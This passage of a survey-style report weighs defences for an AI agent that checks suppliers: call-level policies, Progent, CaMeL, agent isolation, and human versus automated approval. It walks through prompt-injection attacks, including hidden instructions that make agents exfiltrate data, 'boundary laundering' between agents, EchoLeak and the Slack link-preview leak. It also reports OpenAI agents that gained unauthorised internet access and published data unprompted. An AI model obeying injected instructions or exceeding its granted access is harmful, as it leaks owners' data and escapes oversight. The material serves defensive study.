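| Ask the records service whether the packaging supplier will stay solvent until a £400,000 order arrives in March | Refuse | The query contains a free-text field |
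| Look up a company number that the agent read on the packaging supplier's website | Refuse | The number came from a source the policy does not accept |

The last query can be unsafe even though it goes to the right host and contains only a company number. A supplier in difficulty could publish the number of a healthy company with a similar name, and the agent would then report that the supplier was sound. A simpler check, comparing the number with the wholesaler's list of current suppliers, would catch an unknown company's number but not that of another supplier on the list, so the wholesaler needs to track where the number came from.

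If the agent divides its work between two subagents and each may make 3,000 lookups, the wholesaler could exceed its daily limit by sending 6,000. Zhou and Zhang recommend a shared record in which each agent reserves part of the limit before it acts. Each agent must check the remaining amount and reserve its part in a single step, or two agents could both take the last lookup. The wholesaler could also be charged twice for a credit report if an agent repeats a request after a timeout, because the first request may have succeeded even though no reply arrived. The repeated request should carry the same identifier as the first, so that a service able to detect duplicates does not charge again.

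The operations director can read this policy at sign-off and know which lookups it permits. News searches and credit reports would each need their own rule, because the policy blocks them by default.

### Tests of call-level checks

Uchibeke tested the Open Agent Passport, a specification for checking each call. The software that runs the agent pauses every call while a separate program confirms that the agent's signed "passport" is valid and lists the type of action, then compares the arguments with the policy's limits. If the passport has expired or no policy covers the action, the program refuses the call. It signs a record of each decision.

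In a public contest, people tried to talk an AI banking agent into making unauthorised transfers. At the easiest level, where the policy allowed almost any transfer, 588 of 788 attempts (74.6%) succeeded. The model itself declined to propose a transfer in 202 attempts. At the hardest level, which carried a $5,000 prize, none of 879 attempts succeeded.

The zero is less impressive than it seems, because Uchibeke describes the hardest level's policy as having no capabilities and a transfer limit of $0, so no transfer could have succeeded. Elsewhere in the paper, Uchibeke writes that the policy permitted transfers to approved recipients within set limits, which would have been a more demanding test. Either way, the contest shows that persuading the model was not enough to get past the program, but it did not measure whether the agent could still do useful work. It also leaves open whether an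 organisation can write a policy that separates useful calls from harmful ones. Participants also chose their own levels, and Uchibeke founded the company that develops the software.

The check took a median of 53 milliseconds per decision on the company's servers, excluding network time. At that rate, it would add about nine minutes to the supplier-check agent's 10,000 nightly calls if they ran one after another.

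In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a language model drafts a policy for each task from the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent has read any outside material. The policy's rules set which tools the agent may call and with which arguments, and a conventional program enforces them. Rules that forbid a call take priority over rules that allow one, and the program blocks any call that no rule covers. The agent receives the reason for a refusal and can try another method.

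Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two collections of simulated tasks, with GPT-4o running the agent and writing the policies. AgentDojo covers banking, workplace messages, travel, and email and calendars, with injections hidden in the results of the agent's calls. Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%. On Agent Security Bench (ASB), which has ten kinds of agent, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved malicious tools with names and descriptions close to those of legitimate ones, and rules written by hand eliminated these failures.

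Two choices in the AgentDojo test limit what it shows about the supplier check. The researchers allowed non-sensitive read-only tools in every task so that agents could gather information freely. This would let through many of the queries that the wholesaler needs to control, as would the exemption for reading in Pegasus AI Studio. They also left out two attacks that steer an agent towards a different but legitimate hotel, because no rule about permitted calls can stop an agent from making a poor choice among permitted options. For the same reason, a call-level policy would not stop an agent from rating a supplier as sound because of false financial claims on the supplier's website.

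### CaMeL: planning before reading

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, goes further by separating the model that plans from the material that might mislead it. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it works. Applied to one supplier, the process would be as follows:

1. A planning model reads the buyer's request and the descriptions of the tools, but no outside material. It writes a short program: fetch the supplier's number, look up the company, look up any parent company, search the news and summarise the findings.
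2. A special interpreter runs the program and tracks where each value came from.
3. When the program needs to extract something from a web page, a second model reads the page. This "quarantined" model has no tools, and the planning model never reads its answer.
4. Before each call, the interpreter checks the arguments against the organisation's rules on where data may go.

An instruction hidden on the supplier's website could corrupt the summary, but it could not add a new call to the program. It could still influence which planned steps run. If the program looks up a parent company whenever the website names one, a false statement on the website could trigger that lookup. The wholesaler would have approved such lookups in advance, so the possible damage is limited.

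Ma and colleagues tested both systems on 57 AgentDojo tasks, with 389 combinations of task and attack. The table shows the share of legitimate tasks each agent completed when not under attack, and the share of rewritten attacks that succeeded.

| Model running the agent | Tasks completed: no defence | Progent | CaMeL | Attacks succeeding: no defence | Progent | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
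| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% | 63.2% | 26.3% | 52.4% | 7.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2% | 73.7% | 52.6% | 8.7% | 1.5% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2% | 57.9% | 28.1% | 34.7% | 3.6% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 89.5% | 78.9% | 38.6% | 16.5% | 4.6% | 0.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.2% | 63.2% | 40.4% | 1.8% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

CaMeL stopped nearly every attack but reduced the share of tasks completed by 25 to 51 percentage points. Progent reduced it by 4 to 11 points but let more attacks through on most models. The models tested are small or older and have difficulty planning a whole task in advance.

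Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on 112 industrial maintenance tasks in which a coordinating agent delegates to four specialists. It lowered task completion by an average of 21.6 points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. They also had to document the format of every tool's output, because the planning model must write code to handle results it will never read. The wholesaler could write this documentation once for each tool.

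CaMeL also costs more to run. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that the median AgentDojo task needed 2.82 times as much input text and 2.73 times as much output text with CaMeL as without any defence. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), the charges for 17 computer-use tasks, with up to five attempts at each, were $5.40 with CaMeL and $76.07 with Fides, another information-flow system, which tracks labels throughout the agent's work. Neither sum includes the main model that read the screen, which the researchers ran on their own machines. Shi and colleagues give no running costs for Progent, but it adds calls to a model that writes the policy and considers changes to it.

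Better models might make such defences unnecessary, but the evidence is mixed. In another test by Peters-Gill and colleagues, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attack cases without any defence. They warn against relying on this result because it may reflect the particular attacks in the collection. In a large public competition, attackers who adapted their methods had some success against every leading model tested.

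### Isolation between agents

The wholesaler could also divide the work so that no agent has access to both confidential data and untrusted websites. A research agent would receive only a supplier's name, read the web and return a report. A second agent, without web access, would combine the report with purchasing records. An instruction on a supplier's website could then reach only the research agent, which has no prices to reveal.

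The weak point is the report that one isolated agent passes to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues set up three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked the coordinating agent to send a summary of job applicants' details to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. The database contained a hidden instruction to email the details to an outside address. The coordinating agent and the database agent both treated the database's contents as untrusted data, but the coordinating agent put its summary into the message it wrote for the third agent, which handled notifications. That agent treated the whole message as a trusted instruction and also sent the email. The researchers call this "boundary laundering".

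The multi-CaMeL defence gives agents separate channels for instructions and data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains material from a tool, and the receiving agent's planning model never reads what arrives on the data channel. Across five models, the average share of successful attacks was 12.9% with no defence, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent separately and 0.0% with the two channels. In the maintenance tasks, the second channel reduced task completion by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for the two strongest models.

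These tests show that injections could not add steps to the agents' plans. Because the tests ran without any rules on where data may go, they do not show whether confidential data could leave in a step the plan already contained, which is the wholesaler's main concern. The interpreter can also lose track of a value's origin when the value depends on an untrusted condition, so the guarantee relies on fixing that gap.

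### When nobody knows the steps in advance

Least privilege requires someone to know in advance what a task needs. When a buyer asks whether a packaging supplier is in trouble, nobody knows whether the answer lies in the supplier's accounts, its parent company or a news story about a factory fire. A policy written at the start may therefore block the query that would have found the problem.

Defences can severely reduce the number of tasks an agent completes on AgentDyn, a set of 60 relatively open-ended tasks in software development, shopping and everyday assistance. Ma and colleagues found that an agent running GPT-4o-mini completed 28 of the tasks with no defence and 4 with Progent. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the number fell from 22 to 1. Progent could update its policy as it worked, but the updates evidently did not provide what most of the tasks needed. The AgentDyn paper reports that CaMeL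 completed no tasks on any model tested.

A third system, ROPE, did much better. It completed 26 tasks with GPT-4o-mini and 15 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, while fewer than 3% of the rewritten attacks succeeded. ROPE checks whether sensitive values, such as the recipient of a payment, came from the user or from untrusted content, rather than listing the permitted steps. Some of the same researchers developed ROPE, so other researchers need to repeat the comparison. If they get the same result, rules about values work better than rules about steps when an agent takes a step nobody foresaw. The wholesaler's policy already contains such a rule, on the source of the company number, and it applies equally well to an unplanned lookup.

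### Permissions derived from a plan

One reply to the objection is to have the agent propose a plan and then give it only the permissions the plan requires. MiniScope, a system in the survey by Zhou and Zhang, does this. But the plan itself can require excessive permissions, as with the earlier plan to use a risk-scoring service that needs payment histories.

Zhou and Zhang therefore want permissions to influence the choice of plan. The agent should look for a plan that achieves the goal to an acceptable standard using only permissions it has already been granted. Formally, the plan must satisfy A(π) ⊆ G, where A(π) is the set of permissions that plan π requires and G is the set already granted. For the packaging supplier, a plan that uses company lookups and a news search might meet this condition, while the risk-scoring plan would not. If no adequate plan meets it, the agent can request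 a specific additional permission, offer a less complete answer or ask the buyer to clarify the goal.

This works well for the routine part of the supplier check, because the useful steps are fairly predictable and a plan can include branches, such as looking up a parent company if the record names one. It works less well when an investigation turns up something unexpected. In the tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, most failures with CaMeL arose because the agent had committed to a plan before seeing any results. Sometimes a specialist agent could not find the requested data and returned something similar, and the fixed program continued without detecting the mismatch. At the wholesaler, a program that requested this year's accounts might receive last year's and report a failing supplier as healthy.

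### Widening a policy during the task

The other reply is to start with a narrow policy and widen it when the agent discovers a need. In Progent, a language model may propose a new policy after a call. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true, then checks whether the new policy would allow any call that the old one would not. If it would, someone has to approve the change; otherwise, the change takes effect automatically. An injection that deceives the model can still make it propose a wider policy, but the solver will identify the policy as wider.

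Suppose the agent starts with permission to look up all current suppliers, but the buyer's question concerns only one. Progent could restrict the policy to that supplier's number without asking anyone. If a web page recommended a ratings service the wholesaler had never used, adding that service would require approval.

On AgentDojo, only 6% of policy updates needed approval. The results depended on who gave it:

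- With the initial policy and no updates, 2.5% of attacks succeeded.
- With automatic approval of every widening, 1.0% succeeded. Updates can also narrow a policy, which helps to explain why the result improved.
- With a person reviewing the initial policy and every widening, none succeeded.

The last result assumes a reviewer with strong security awareness who would, for example, never allow payments to unrestricted recipients. It doesn't show how well the method would work with a busy purchasing manager. Even a 6% rate can create a lot of work. If the agent proposed one update for each of 2,000 suppliers, the reviewer would get 120 requests a night, which would take four hours at two minutes each. Open-ended investigations would probably need more widenings than AgentDojo's tasks, most of which specify the action the user wants.

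Approvers also need to know where a request came from. Zhou and Zhang distinguish information that helps an agent use its existing permission from requests for more permission. A company record that names a parent company helps the agent make a lookup that the wholesaler's policy already allows. An instruction on a website to consult a ratings service is a request for a new destination, which the website's content cannot authorise. The request should therefore show the approver which document prompted it and what additional data would leave the company.

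They also suggest authorising a limited exploration first and requiring separate approval for anything further. The wholesaler could let the agent explore its internal records and make lookups under the fixed policy. During the day, the purchasing manager would decide on requests to go beyond this. Overnight, the system would refuse any such request, and the checks involved would wait until morning.

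## Whether people or automated reviewers stop more dangerous requests

Fixed rules don't settle every request, so the purchasing manager or an automated reviewer still has to decide the rest. In August 2026, as it made auto mode the default in Claude Code, Anthropic published a study in which people did far worse than auto mode on the same dangerous commands.

### Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers

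Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew the study was an evaluation but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the prompt's text changed, so the dangerous command never ran.

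The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Asking a tester as well as auto mode would have stopped only six more commands, and 110 would still have got past both.

Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. Because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even near the start, most of the misses cannot be explained by approval fatigue, the usual explanation, in which people read requests less carefully after approving many of them. Fatigue may not explain all of the later fall either, since the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

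### Approval rates and harm in real use

According to Anthropic, Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents. The 97% figure is weak evidence of carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests if one in a thousand were dangerous. The rejections show that people read plans closely enough to object, but they may object because a plan solves the wrong problem rather than because it is dangerous.

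Users' settings are better evidence that people avoid the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any command and another 43% had rules almost as broad. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts turned off.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files, so the user could not make an informed decision. Some reports involved both problems.

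Anthropic also compared the harm in real sessions with manual approval and in auto mode, using sessions that its safety system had flagged in May and June 2026. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

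These percentages cover only flagged sessions. Users also chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. Since many users have broad allow rules, some of the harmful actions in "manual" sessions may have run without an approval prompt.

### Doubts about the comparison

With 1,053 testers, chance could move the 13.6% figure by only about two percentage points either way. The result may not apply as well outside the study, because the testers were not working on their own systems and lost nothing by approving a destructive command. A developer whose own database was at risk might read each command more carefully.

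The task was also coding, and the commands were obviously dangerous. The supplier-check agent's question about the March order contains no suspicious command, and a reviewer has to know something about the wholesaler's business to see the harm in it. The purchasing manager has that knowledge, while an automated reviewer has only the rules and context the software gives it.

Anthropic sells the product that did better. It does not report how many harmless commands auto mode blocked in the same sessions, and a reviewer could reach 89% by blocking many harmless commands as well. In the March tests, auto mode blocked 0.4% of harmless calls, which suggests that it did not do this. Simon Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection.

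Anthropic bases those claims partly on a test it commissioned from Trajectory Labs. None of the 720 attempted injections succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with no permission checks, so the models account for most of the auto mode result. The reviewer may have mattered more in OpenAI's Codex, where 19.03% of attempts succeeded with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review.

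### Other studies of human approval

Other researchers found much higher refusal rates than Anthropic did. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. Players missed 11.7% of the obviously destructive commands but about a third of those that sent data out or read stored credentials. They also blocked many safe commands. Only about a fifth of players caught every threat while blocking at most one in five safe commands.

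Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. In one, the assistant proposed to read recent bank transactions to help with a travel budget. Participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions, but about a third of these participants allowed the assistant to read the transactions.

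In another group, a model allowed eight of the 18 actions and referred the other ten to the participant. Those ten included all seven overreaching actions, of which participants blocked 53.9%, so this figure also measures people's decisions. Fewer prompts did not make participants stricter, though 18 actions may be too few to cause much fatigue.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a better prompt helps. In one scenario, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A hidden instruction leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, so the request looks harmless unless the reviewer knows how the agent made the file.

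Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions, half of them on unsafe requests. They approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests when shown a short description of the action, 43.3% when shown the exact details of the call, and 32.5% when shown the user's original restriction and a full log of earlier steps. Approvals fell to 24.2% with a fourth version that linked the relevant steps and stated their combined effect, though the difference between the last two versions could be due to chance. But the median decision took 33 seconds with the fourth version, up from 16 with the short description, and approval of legitimate requests fell from 91.7% to 85.8%.

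| Study | Reviewers | How common the dangerous or overreaching requests were | Share that people stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One per session | 13.6% |
| scalex.dev | Players in over 40,000 games | About 34% | About 66% |
| Yan, every action approved by hand | 34 non-developers | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 20 volunteers | Half | 45.0% |
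| Hossain and colleagues, combined effect shown | 20 volunteers | Half | 75.8% |

The tasks differ too much to compare exactly, but people did best when dangerous requests were common. The game's players also knew they were looking for threats. The purchasing manager is more like Anthropic's testers, who encountered one dangerous request without warning.

### The test of 128 ambiguous scenarios

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) report the worst results for auto mode in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They wrote 128 requests for four kinds of operations work: cancelling computing jobs, restarting services, deleting stored files and deleting branches of code. The requests varied in how precisely they named the target, how many objects they covered and how important the affected system was. For each request, an answer key listed the objects the agent was allowed to change.

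The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and attempted 253 actions that would change something. Another Claude model compared each action with the answer key, and a person who checked 50 of its judgements agreed with 44. Auto mode let through 115 of the 142 actions that went beyond the permitted scope, a miss rate of 81.0%, compared with 17% in the March tests.

Part of the gap comes from actions that the reviewer never checked. Auto mode exempts most file edits inside the project folder from review, and the agent often edited a file directly when it could not find the proper command. These edits made up 51 of the 142 out-of-scope actions. The reviewer checked the other 91 and missed 64 of them (70.3%). It also blocked 31.9% of the permitted actions it checked.

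The choice of requests explains much of the remaining difference. The March tests used overreaches that a person had already recognised, whereas Ji and colleagues deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets close together. For instance, some of their requests referred to "the stale jobs" in a range of tickets, but the answer key allowed the agent to cancel only the user's own jobs.

Ji and colleagues say the answer key mechanically applies each request's wording. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, cast doubt on this. They ran the same requests on newer versions of the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, and recorded 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 of which broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. The reviewers approved between 54% and 93%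 of the out-of-scope actions.

Yang and colleagues then added one statement of scope to each request, such as a limit to the user's own files in one project, and had the reviewers judge the same actions again.

| Reviewer | Out-of-scope actions approved: original request | With scope stated | Permitted actions blocked: original request | With scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
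| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

When the agents repeated all 128 tasks with the scope stated, none proposed an out-of-scope action. Using a stronger model as the reviewer did not give a comparable improvement. The scope statements came from the answer key, so they were complete, which a company's own rules may not be.

Some errors remained because a command contained only an identifier. In a separate test, models that knew the scope missed 60% of out-of-scope job cancellations when they could not see the results of earlier calls, and 4% when they could. The wholesaler has the same problem with company numbers, since a reviewer that sees only the number cannot tell whether it belongs to a current supplier. The fixed policy in the previous section can check this against the purchasing database.

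Neither test included human reviewers, so the 81% does not show that people would have done better. A stranger reading "the stale jobs" would lack the same rules that the automated reviewer lacked. But the user who wrote the request would know which jobs they meant, which is the main advantage a person could have.

### If 10 calls in 100,000 are dangerous

Suppose the supplier-check agent makes 100,000 calls over ten nights, an automated reviewer checks them all, and 10 are dangerous. If the reviewer performs as auto mode did in March, it would wrongly block 0.4% of the safe calls and miss 17% of the dangerous ones.

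| | Total | Blocked | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe calls | 99,990 | About 400 | About 99,590 |
| Dangerous calls | 10 | About 8 | About 2 |

People reading all 100,000 calls at 30 seconds each would need 833 hours. If they did no better than Anthropic's testers, they would stop one or two of the ten dangerous calls. The automated reviewer is clearly better on these figures, but the figures apply only if it knows the scope. At the rates Ji and colleagues found for the actions it checked, the reviewer would block almost 32,000 safe calls and catch only three dangerous ones.

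A person who reviews the 408 blocked calls will again find that dangerous calls are rare, with nearly 50 false alarms for each one. At two minutes per call, the review would take more than 13 hours. If the person misses dangerous calls as often as the testers did, they would release seven of the eight. The automated reviewer's stated reasons might make the person more careful, but the wholesaler should not rely on that.

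A blocked call should therefore stay blocked unless someone has a specific reason to release it. The agent can often continue by a safer method. The security team can look for patterns in the blocks instead of reviewing each one individually. If 300 of the false alarms were lookups in the same foreign register, one new rule could prevent them all.

The two dangerous calls that got through are much harder to find. A random check of 1,000 allowed calls would have about a 2% chance of including either of them. The team would be more likely to find them by checking every call of a risky type, such as questions in the agent's own words.

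### Where to use people's attention

Microsoft argues that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to people, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). A simulation in *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) gives this some support. Turan modelled a reviewer who makes no mistakes at first but becomes less reliable after 25 reviews. When the reviewer received all 125 actions in the test, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when the reviewer received 64% of the actions. This result follows from Turan's assumption about how people tire, and Turan calls for a study with real reviewers.

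The best evidence is for having people define the scope in advance, because Yang and colleagues measured the effect on the same actions. But giving people a form for their rules is not enough. A third group in the study set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreaching requests that came back to them. They blocked about 40% of overreaching actions, a smaller share than either of the other groups.

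The operations director should therefore settle as many cases as possible at sign-off and keep "ask" for queries that depend on facts nobody has yet. For those queries, the purchasing manager needs to see more than the agent's next call, such as a warning that the query would reveal a £400,000 delivery in March to the records company, and that the figure came from the purchasing database. The 39% rejection rate for plans also provides some indirect support for plan approval.

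### A trial on data queries

None of these studies tests the wholesaler's choice directly. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes identifying what influences people's permission decisions and using those factors to automate the decisions. But a model that predicts what a buyer would allow may also repeat the buyer's mistakes. A trial needs an answer key that independent specialists write beforehand from the company's policy.

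The trial could use real purchasing staff, a copy of their own company's data and a simulated records service, so that nothing confidential leaves. It would compare four arrangements:

- Staff approve each query from an ordinary prompt.
- Staff also see where the data came from and what the query would reveal.
- An automated reviewer applies the company's written rules.
- The automated reviewer decides most queries and passes uncertain ones to staff with the fuller explanation.

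About one query in 200 should be dangerous, so that staff do not come to expect danger. Some of the dangerous queries should be obvious, such as one containing bank details. Others should resemble the question about the March order, or a series of lookups that is revealing only as a whole. The researchers should count the dangerous queries missed, the useful ones blocked and the failing suppliers found, and measure the staff time used.

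A trial would need about 200 dangerous queries per arrangement to distinguish a miss rate of 10% from one of 20%. If one query in 200 is dangerous, that means about 40,000 queries per arrangement, or 160,000 for all four. Where staff read every query, at half a minute each, 40 buyers sharing the work would each spend just over eight hours on one arrangement. The trial would need more buyers if some read much more carefully than others.

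If staff with the fuller prompt caught revealing questions that the automated reviewer missed, the wholesaler should keep sending such questions to the purchasing manager. If both missed them, the wholesaler should give the agent fixed templates instead of letting it write its own questions to outside sources.

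## Whether approving the connection is enough

If approving the source and the credential were enough, the wholesaler could avoid most of the work of writing templates and reviewing queries. Several recent failures test that idea. In August 2025, a thief used access tokens stolen from Drift, an AI chat agent sold by the software company Salesloft, to copy business records from its customers. In October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance after using one of its internal AI tools. Researchers also found two flaws before any known theft, EchoLeak in Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant and a link-preview flaw in Anthropic's connector for the messaging service Slack. By contrast, in September 2026 an OpenAI research model gained limited internet access that nobody had authorised.

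| Case | Valid permission | What went unchecked | Loss | Approach most likely to have changed the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salesloft Drift, August 2025 (theft) | Customers had let Drift read their records | Who was using the token, and from where | Business records and passwords; over 700 organisations potentially affected | Fixed rules on where a token works; identity controls that tie it to its holder |
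| EchoLeak, June 2025 (researchers' finding) | Copilot could read what its user could read | Whether private data was leaving on an outsider's instruction | None, according to Microsoft | Fixed rules, especially information-flow control |
| Slack connector, July 2025 (researcher's finding) | The agent could post messages | What Slack would do with a link in a message | No known theft | Fixed rules on links and previews |
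| Binance, October 2026 (theft) | Probably an engineer's access to the AI tool | Whether the engineer was in control of the computer | About $6.3 billion, of which $2.85 billion was later frozen or intercepted | Possibly human approval, depending on what the tool could do |
| OpenAI, September 2026 (contrast) | None | Whether the network block worked | No reported theft; an 11-day pause | Fixed rules, with a second independent barrier |

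### Valid credentials in the wrong hands

Drift's customers had connected it to Salesforce, where they kept customer records and support cases. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports Google's finding that, from 8 August, the thief used the stolen tokens to count the records in customers' Salesforce accounts, export large numbers of them and search the results for passwords and keys to other systems. Salesforce accepted the tokens because they were genuine, and no flaw in Salesforce itself caused the theft.

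The Hacker News (2025) reported that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. One was Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, which found 104 of its own API tokens in its stolen support cases. It replaced them all and saw no sign of misuse.

The thief queried Salesforce directly, so the queries would have bypassed any approval gate or automated reviewer attached to Drift's agent. The theft involved no error by a language model and could have happened with an ordinary program whose supplier stored its customers' tokens. The case is therefore evidence about connections in general, not about agents that choose their own queries.

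Identity controls would have helped somewhat. Short token lifetimes would not have been enough, because the thief also had refresh tokens. DPoP, which ties a token to a secret key, would have helped unless the thief had also copied the key from the supplier's systems. Narrow permissions did limit the damage in one part of the attack, where the thief also used Drift tokens to read email in Google Workspace. Larsen and colleagues report that these tokens could open only the few accounts that customers had specifically connected to Drift.

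A simple fixed rule stopped the attack at Okta, an identity provider that was also a Drift customer. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* reports that someone tried a stolen Drift token on the company's Salesforce account and failed because Okta accepted connections only from listed internet addresses. The case is close to a natural experiment, although Okta sells security products and had good reason to publicise its success. CyberScoop reports that many companies don't set such limits because the work is manual and needs help from every supplier in the chain.

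If the wholesaler rented its agent from an outside supplier, the supplier might hold a token for the purchasing database. The sign-off record for the nightly program limits where queries may go, but the wholesaler would also need a rule on which addresses the database accepts queries from.

The Binance theft depended on credentials too, but the attackers took longer to get them. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the exchange's incident report. In June, an engineer downloaded a tampered developer tool. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials, but the attackers had already learned about the engineer's duties and colleagues. In September, they infected a second engineer's computer through a fake job interview. On 20 October, they used that computer and an internal AI tool to take control of two wallet developers'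 systems. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to attack the service that signs transfers from Binance's wallets.

Constantin does not explain what the AI tool was permitted to do, so any judgement about the four approaches depends on assumptions about its permissions. If the tool could change colleagues' systems, requiring those colleagues' approval first might have exposed the attack, provided the attackers did not control the device that received the request. If the tool only found information, requiring approval for changes would not have stopped it, and narrower read access would have mattered more. The tool was also only one part of the attack, since the attackers used stolen credentials for the final theft.

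Binance has since rebuilt systems and withdrawn the affected engineers' credentials, according to *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (Cabral, 2026). Withdrawing credentials ends access, but the attacker keeps what they have already learned, as the first engineer's case showed in June.

### Permission to read and permission to send

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using a person's email and files, and it can read whatever that person can read. Researchers at Aim Labs found a flaw, EchoLeak, that let an outsider send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot pass private data back to the sender. The outsider didn't need to steal a credential, and the recipient didn't have to click on anything. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that Aim Labs told Microsoft in January 2025 and that Microsoft finished its fix in May, a month before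 the researchers published. Microsoft states that no attacker obtained user data, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*.

In the EchoLeak attack, Copilot had permission to read the files, but the outsider had no permission to receive them. In a blog post on agents and identity, Okta argues that such systems check access when an agent retrieves data but fail to check who will receive the output. This is too strong for EchoLeak, because Microsoft did have safeguards against the attack. Reddy and Gujral explain in *EchoLeak* that the attack had to evade a Microsoft classifier for prompt injections and get round a safeguard that removed links. These defences relied on recognising suspicious text or links, whereas information-flow control would have checked where the data came from and whether this recipient could have it.

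Human approval would have helped only if Copilot had treated the outgoing request as an action and shown it to the user. Similarly, an automated reviewer could have helped only if it had seen the request.

The flaw in Anthropic's Slack connector, an MCP server that let an agent post messages, shows how easily a reviewer could miss a way for data to leak. When a message contains a link, Slack may contact the linked site to prepare a preview. NIST's *CVE-2025-34072 Detail* explains that untrusted text could lead an agent to post a link with sensitive data in its address. Slack's preview software would then send the data to whoever ran the site. The flaw affected every installation with default settings, according to VulnCheck's *Anthropic Slack MCP Server Data Exfiltration via Link Unfurling*.

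An outbound proxy would have detected only a message to Slack, an approved destination. A person asked to approve the message might have thought only colleagues would receive it. The wholesaler could prevent the leak by switching off previews for the agent's messages or by blocking links the agent has built itself. An effect contract of the kind Zhou and Zhang propose should list the preview as one of the ways the tool sends data.

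Permission to read covers who may read which data, but permission to send must also specify the recipient and often the purpose. The agent may read every kind of data in the supplier check, yet the rules already set for that check give a different result for each kind.

| Data | Agent may read | Records service may receive | News search may receive | Sales clerk may see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company number | Yes | Yes | No | No |
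| Supplier's name | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Delivery date | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Purchase price | Yes | No | No | No |

A sign-off that recorded only the "agent may read" column would leave the agent to work out the other twelve answers for itself.

An agent can need permission to send data even when the data is public. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, describes agents that found freely available information from the US Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet, although nobody had told them to publish anything. The posts revealed no secrets, but an agent that posted the wholesaler's list of doubtful suppliers could harm those companies, even if every entry came from public accounts.

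Okta proposes that an agent answering in a shared space retrieve only what every member of that space may see. In its example of the problem, which comes from the OpenID Foundation, a junior analyst in a Slack channel asks a finance chief's agent about the pay budget, and the agent replies with executives' salaries because the finance chief may see them. Under Okta's rule, an agent in a channel shared by the wholesaler's buyers and sales clerks could use suppliers' names and delivery dates but not prices.

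This rule works for colleagues because the identity provider has a record of their permissions. The records company has no right to read anything in the purchasing database, so the same rule would block every lookup. Outside recipients need a written release rule like the one in the table. The rule for colleagues also has to account for people who join a channel later and can read its old messages.

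### Why an approval goes stale

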